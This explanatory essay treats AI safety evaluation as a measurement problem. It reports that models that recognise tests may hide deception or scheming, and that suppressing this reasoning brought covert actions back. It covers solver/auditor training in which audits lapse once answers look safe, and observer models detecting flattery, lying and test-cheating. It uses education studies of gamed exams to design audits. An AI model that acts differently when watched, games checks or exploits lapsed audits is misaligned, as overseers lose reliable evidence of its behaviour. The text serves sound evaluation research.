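How much a model's recognition of a test weakens a safety claim depends on the kind of claim. A claim that a model *can* do something needs only one example, so it still holds. A claim about how *often* a model does something becomes weaker, and may only give a lower or upper bound. When the claim is that a rate stays below a limit, the true rate can turn out to be above it, particularly for deception and other behaviour that a model might hold back during a test. If nobody can estimate the ED, Vishwarupe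 and colleagues call the claim undetermined and treat it as weakened until someone can.

Applied to the corrections above, this gives roughly the following.

| Correction | What the evaluator can claim | What would have to be true to claim more |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model failed in 5% of these tests | Recognition has no effect on failures, or a known one |
| Count only runs that don't mention a test | 7% of those runs failed | The silent runs did not recognise the test, and their scenarios match the discarded ones |
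| Make the test more realistic | The failure rate in settings that resemble a named use | The model cannot tell these settings from that use, or does not act on the difference |
| Steer the model | Suppressing these signals raised failures from 0% to at most 9% | The steered model behaves as it would in deployment |

In the case of OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on scheming, for example, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the developers say that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions. They would not yet let the developers claim a reduction in real use, because suppressing the models' reasoning about tests brought some of those actions back. To support that claim, the developers would have to repeat the same tasks with the same version of the model in settings that closely resemble real use, and score both sets of runs in the same way.

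The weak point of this approach is deciding what counts as real use. A model's users do many different things, and an evaluator can get a different ED for each setting chosen to represent them. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several settings, but so far they have applied their method only to published results. Some tests have no counterpart in real use. The UK AI Security Institute cautioned that the rates in its replacement scenarios, in which a model learns that a newer one will replace it, did not indicate rates in normal use. The institute meant the rates for comparing models, but even that is harder when one model mentions the test ten times as often as another, because the difference in their scores could come from recognising the test instead of from safer behaviour.

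## Testing whether a correction still works and replacing it when it fails

An evaluator that applies the same correction to everyone can't tell from its own records how much of the correction reporters are cancelling. It can find out by randomly assigning reporters slightly different corrections and comparing their reports. The Kenya experiment randomised whole scoring rules, but an evaluator that subtracts a fixed amount only has to vary that amount.

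### A test in five steps

1. Write down in advance which results would lead to changing or dropping the correction.
2. Keep every raw report, with a note of the correction that applied to it.
3. Divide the reporters into groups at random, give each group a slightly different correction and tell each group its own.
4. Audit a random sample from every group against the truth.
5. Compare the groups on a few features that the correction doesn't cover.

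Suppose all the developers have b = 9 and k = 0.5, and their systems' true scores average 60. One group faces a correction of 6 and reports 70 on average, which is 10 points too high. The other faces a correction of 10 and reports 72.7, which is 12.7 points too high. Because the developers were assigned to groups at random, the average true scores should be about the same, and the difference of 2.7 points is the response to 4 extra points of correction. The offset share is 2.7/4, or about two-thirds.

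The evaluator can calculate this without knowing any true scores. It needs the audits to find the remaining bias, which is 4 points in the first group and 2.7 in the second. It also needs the raw reports, because someone who saw only the corrected averages, 64 and 62.7, could easily miss that 4 extra points of correction had lowered scores by just 1.3.

Safety differs so much between systems that a gap of 2.7 points is hard to detect. If reports have a standard deviation of 20, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5 percent significance level requires this many reports in each group:

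n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20²/d²

| Corrections compared | Expected difference in reports | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 0.67 | about 14,000 |
| 6 and 10 | 2.67 | about 880 |
| 6 and 18 | 8 | about 100 |

With larger gaps between corrections, the test needs less data but is less fair. If one group's scores are reduced by 6 points and the other's by 10, a developer that never inflates its scores loses 4 more points in the second group than it would in the first. If the second correction is 18, it loses 12 more.

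Even 880 reports per group would show little more than that developers respond to the correction, because the 95 percent interval for the offset share would run from about 0.2 to 1.1. If the share were 0.2, a correction of 7.5 points would remove the original 6-point bias, but if it were 1.1, no correction would. Estimating the share to within 0.1 either way would take about 19,000 reports per group.

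Audits can provide the same information from far fewer reports. Each audit compares a report with the true score of the same system, so differences between systems don't affect the comparison. If the gaps between report and truth have a standard deviation of 5, then 55 audited reports per group are as informative as 880 unaudited ones. But the evaluator has to choose which reports to audit at random. If it audits only the highest scores, it will overestimate inflation, because exaggeration helped to make those scores high.

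When there is a pass mark, it also helps to check the distribution of raw reports. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) describes how graders of New York's high-school exit exams raised the scores of 40 percent of the students who had fallen just short of passing. Manipulation like this leaves too few scores just below the mark and too many just above it. If the pass mark is 70, the raw scores of developers who aim for it would cluster at 76 in one group and 80 in the other. A cluster with an innocent cause, such as how the form awards points, would appear at the same raw score in both groups.

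In the fifth step, the evaluator checks whether the bias has moved to another feature. If a stronger length correction makes one group's answers more cheerful than the other's, cheerfulness has probably become another way to get higher scores from the judge, whether through developers' choices or their training runs. The list of features to check should be short, because if an evaluator tests 20 unaffected features at the 5 percent level, about one will seem to differ by chance.

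If the groups' raw reports hardly differ but the audits still show bias, the correction was the wrong size and refitting should fix it. With an offset share of two-thirds, the evaluator can calculate the full correction of 18 and decide whether honest developers can bear it. With a share of 90 percent, the correction would have to be ten times the original bias, and replacing it makes more sense.

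### How the comparison can fail

The most common obstacle is likely to be a shortage of independent reporters. If 20 developers submit 44 reports each, the evaluator has 880 reports, but each developer's reports all reflect one company's decisions. If the correlation between reports from the same developer is 0.2, the 880 reports carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator of those models can't run this test. A training team, by contrast, can train several copies of one model under different penalties. Each copy counts as one unit, however many answers it writes.

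Groups may also learn about each other. Suppose the developers hear that some of them face a correction of 6 and others 10, and they all come to expect 8. Both groups then inflate by 11.3 points and their raw reports match, so the offset share appears to be zero when it is two-thirds. Hiding the corrections from both groups would have the same result, because developers can only respond to a correction they expect.

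Without trusted true scores to check against, the evaluator can measure how developers respond to a correction but can't tell whether the corrected scores are too high or too low. The averages of 70 and 72.7 fit developers with b = 9 whose systems have an average true score of 60. They fit equally well if the average true score is 66 and the developers have no wish to exaggerate (b = 0) but add points to offset a correction they think unfair. The first group's corrected scores are 4 points too high if b = 9, where the right correction is 18, and 2 points too low if b = 0, where no correction is needed. A small number of trusted labels can show which case is true, as they did for AI judges.

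Developers may also not respond until their next generation of models, in which case a six-month test would find no response. If they are halfway through adjusting when the evaluator measures the response, the offset share will again appear to be one-third, and detecting an offset of that size takes about 3,500 reports per group. The evaluator therefore has to keep each group on its correction through at least one new generation and analyse each round's results separately.

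### Giving schools their old test again

Education researchers faced the same problem when American school districts began judging teachers by test scores. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban district that had changed its third-grade test after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 randomly chosen schools, four years after teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it.

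Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling. The figures are for the median school.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | not given | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The district's published results showed mathematics scores falling when the new test arrived and then recovering fully. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 were four months behind those of 1986. After adjusting for the old test's older and easier norms, the researchers put the median school at 3.7 in mathematics. That was average, and six months below the school's well-above-average result on the new test, the only one of the two that the district had prepared for.

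The reading results are less clear. Scores on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986, but the adjusted result for 1990 was almost the same as the result on the new test, where scores had barely risen since 1987. The district may once have prepared its pupils for the old reading test and never learned to do so for the new one, or the pupils' reading may really have declined.

The gap probably isn't due to pupils making less effort on a test that didn't count. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving about 135 pupils a second version of the *new* test, also without consequences. The pupils' median was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both versions, and their medians in reading and vocabulary differed by no more than two percentile points. However, practice from the first sitting could have hidden some of the effect of low effort.

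The study shows that scores on one test didn't carry over to another, but it gives weaker evidence about why. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, attributes inflated scores to lax test security, whatever the stakes, and argues that the studies that attribute them to high stakes left out other variables. The cause matters to an evaluator because tighter security stops leaks but doesn't stop teachers from drilling pupils on familiar kinds of question. Randomly varying the stakes could separate the two explanations, which an audit test can't do.

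Most measurement specialists now accept that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is inadequate once schools are held accountable for the results. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a standard handbook, treats this as established. The evaluator's audits from the years before any correction have the same limitation.

### Audit questions inside the live test

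*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes practical drawbacks of separate audit tests. The usual audit test in the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Audit tests also rarely use the same scale as the test they check, and schools may exclude different pupils from each. The paper proposes putting audit questions into the live test instead, where pupils have good reason to try.

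The design depends on how teachers raise scores. In *reallocation*, they spend more time on topics the test covers and less on those it leaves out. Pupils do improve on the tested topics, but the total score overstates what they know of the subject. In *coaching*, they teach incidental details of the test. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam told pupils that questions on Pythagoras's theorem would usually have whole-number answers, so knowing the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 would be enough for most of them.

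Reallocation and coaching need different audit questions. Content questions reveal reallocation by covering important material that the live test omits. Style questions reveal coaching by covering the same material as the live test in an unfamiliar form, such as a right-angled triangle with sides in a different ratio. In a safety evaluation, a content question might test a hazard the standard benchmark leaves out, and a style question might put a benchmark request into an ordinary work email.

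If test designers include audit questions from the first year, all the questions share one scale, so the gap between audit and ordinary questions is easy to interpret. But the designers don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn to recognise the audit questions too. Rotating several blocks of audit questions reduces that risk. If the designers wait a few years, they can study the preparation books first, but the scale may no longer be reliable by then. Designers repeat some questions each year to compare results across years, and coaching makes those questions look easier, which pushes the whole scale up by an unknown amount.

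In that case, Koretz and Béguin suggest comparing the gap between ordinary and audit scores across groups of schools. Suppose schools under heavy pressure score 12 points higher on ordinary questions than on audit questions, while schools under light pressure score 5 points higher. Some of each gap may come from audit questions being harder, but that part is the same for both groups. The 7-point difference between the gaps is therefore extra inflation in the schools under heavy pressure. The method can't detect inflation that all schools share.

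The first three trials of audit questions used mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented score inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports that the questions worked as expected in many of the trials, even though the trials were severely biased against finding anything.

### Making exaggeration more expensive

When reporters cancel most of a correction, the evaluator can switch to evidence that is harder to fake, which raises k, the difficulty of misreporting. If k rises from 0.5 to 2, developers with b = 9 inflate by 3 points instead of 6 when there is no correction, and the correction needed to remove the error falls from 18 to 4.5. For instance, hands-on testing by outsiders is harder to doctor than a self-rating, but it may cover less. If the new test measures only misuse safeguards, developers may move effort there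 from reliability, which is another case of reallocation.

Audits with fines can raise k without changing the evidence. Suppose the evaluator audits a random share q of reports and fines a developer F times the square of the gap between the raw report and the truth. If the developer considers only average costs, k rises by qF. With 10 percent of reports audited and F = 85, k rises from 0.5 to 9. Developers then inflate by 0.9 points, and a correction of 1 point is enough to offset this, so an honest developer loses 1 point instead of 18.

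If the evaluator can audit only 1 percent of reports, F has to be 850, and a fine that large may be unlawful or more than a small company can pay. Audit errors also lead to fines for honest developers. If the auditor's estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points, honest developers pay an average of 765 units per audit, compared with a total loss of 27 units for an unaudited developer. The evaluator could refund that average after every audit without changing the incentive, because the refund doesn't depend on the report.

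### When good behaviour weakens the auditor

Fines deter only while somebody keeps auditing, and good results give auditors a reason to stop. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* by training two language models, a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that selects which answers to check. The approach comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. For the models, an incentive means only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

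The solver gains something from a bad answer that looks good, which can be called the temptation. It loses a penalty if the auditor catches it. The auditor gains a reward for each catch, and pays a cost for each audit and a further cost for each false alarm. Neither has a reason to change when

- the share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost)/(catch reward + false-alarm cost), and
- the share of answers audited = temptation/penalty.

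If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for an audit and loses 2 for a false alarm, 75 percent of answers are good. With a temptation of 1 and a penalty of 4, the auditor checks 25 percent of all answers.

Doubling the solver's penalty to 8 leaves the share of good answers at 75 percent and halves the share of answers audited, to 12.5 percent. The solver's answers improve at first, but audits then catch too few bad answers to be worth doing, so the auditor checks fewer and the solver's answers get worse again. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching bad answers, rather than the solver's penalty, raises the share of good answers to 86 percent.

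In practice the two models may never settle at this balance. Agarwal and colleagues show that models near it generally don't move towards it, so training can cycle. The solver improves, and training teaches the auditor to stop checking just when the solver looks safest. The solver then gets worse and the auditor starts checking again. A regulator that cuts its audit budget after several years of clean audits would repeat the pattern.

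One proposed remedy is to keep changing the rewards. In an experiment with this method, a solver and an auditor began as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each of 80 rounds, a controller scored the outcomes, giving 1 for a correct program that the auditor let pass, 0.5 for a bug it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug it missed. The controller then chose the next round's rewards from eight tables, favouring those that had done well but still trying those whose performance was uncertain.

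| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all attempts and refusals, after training |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, correct or incorrect only | 60.8% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed table | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The rate before training was 61.9 percent, so only the changing rewards made much difference. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong programs 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent under the simpler fixed rewards. But it declined far more often and solved fewer tasks. It also did worse than the original model by the controller's scoring, because the balance it had learned between trying and declining didn't suit the new tasks.

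Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain some of the gap. Most safety claims also lack anything like the tests that show whether a program works.

A simpler safeguard is to fix the audit rate in advance, whatever the audits find. An evaluator could also plant errors for the auditor to catch. With the payoffs above, auditing stops being worthwhile once more than 75 percent of answers are good. If the solver is right 95 percent of the time, planted errors would have to make up about 21 percent of what the auditor sees for auditing to stay worthwhile. That is a large share, but it would be smaller if audits took fewer resources.

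### Rewarding a model for accuracy about itself

Another replacement is to reward the reporter for accuracy, with nothing extra for a flattering report. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this by adding a second role, called an observer, to a model that already acts as an assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant, such as whether it ran the code it claims to have run. Training rewards answers that match the assistant's behaviour in samples the observer can't see, and a separate process keeps the assistant's behaviour close to what it was.

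On held-out tests that included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking the assistant the same questions gave 0.776, and having an outside model read the transcripts gave 0.828. Two larger models trained on the same examples reached 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing the assistant's internal workings seems to help. Training the assistant this way directly, without a separate role, gave 0.877.

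Nobody in this experiment penalised the assistant for what the observer revealed, so the result shows that a model can learn to report on itself well when its reports have no consequences. Penalties could train the assistant to misbehave in ways the observer misses. They could also make the observer less accurate, because both roles share the same weights.

### Predictors that influence what they predict

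Accuracy is a safe thing to reward only if the prediction can't change the outcome. In the earlier example of a coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast, a forecast of 75 percent was exactly right, but one of about 83 percent had a smaller average squared error. Writing p for the forecast and q for the true chance, both as fractions, q = 0.6 + 0.2p, and the average squared error works out as

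0.6p² − p + 0.6,

and its slope at 0.75 is −0.1, so training that minimises this error pushes the forecast past the correct one.

Treutlein and Hudson analyse a way to remove this incentive called a stop-gradient, an instruction in the training code to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the model. With q held constant, the slope of the error is 2(p − q), which is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance q, so training stops at 0.75. The predictor's forecasts still change q, but training doesn't reward it for changing q.

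Ordinary training on observed outcomes already has this property, because each update treats the outcome as fixed and only adjusts the model toward the forecast that would have fit it. Reinforcement learning generally lacks it, because it strengthens any forecast that was followed by a good score, including those that scored well by changing the event.

A stop-gradient doesn't make the forecast harmless. Treutlein and Hudson prove that a predictor trained with one stops changing its forecast only at a fixed point, where the forecast is correct once people have reacted to it. If a forecast gets the best score for the outcome it causes, and the scoring rule gives the best score only to the true probability, the forecast must equal that probability. Refitting a correction works the same way, because the evaluator takes last year's inflation as given, so it also ends at a stable point.

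There may be several fixed points, and some may be very harmful. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing would be accurate, but so would a forecast of 95 percent, because it would cause a panic. A predictor that minimises its squared error would forecast 95 percent, since its average squared error would be about 0.05 instead of 0.16. With the stop-gradient, training no longer favours the forecast with the lower error, but it could still end at 95 percent if it started nearby. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider it safest to have predictors forecast only things they can't influence.

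Selection can also bring back the incentive for predictors to influence events. If a company tries many training methods and keeps the one whose predictors had the smallest total error in use, it will tend to keep a method whose predictors influenced events, even if every update had a stop-gradient.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a stricter rule that would exclude this. Under "consequence-invariant" training, a predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, and the consequences of using its predictions never affect its training or the choice of later predictors. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous ones are rare to begin with and nothing in the training favours them. The first condition rests on an argument that serious harm would take many coordinated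 errors, and nobody can yet check whether this holds for a real system. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

If a predictor trained under this rule were used to set corrections, it couldn't learn from developers' reactions to them, so it would have to estimate the offset share from older evidence.
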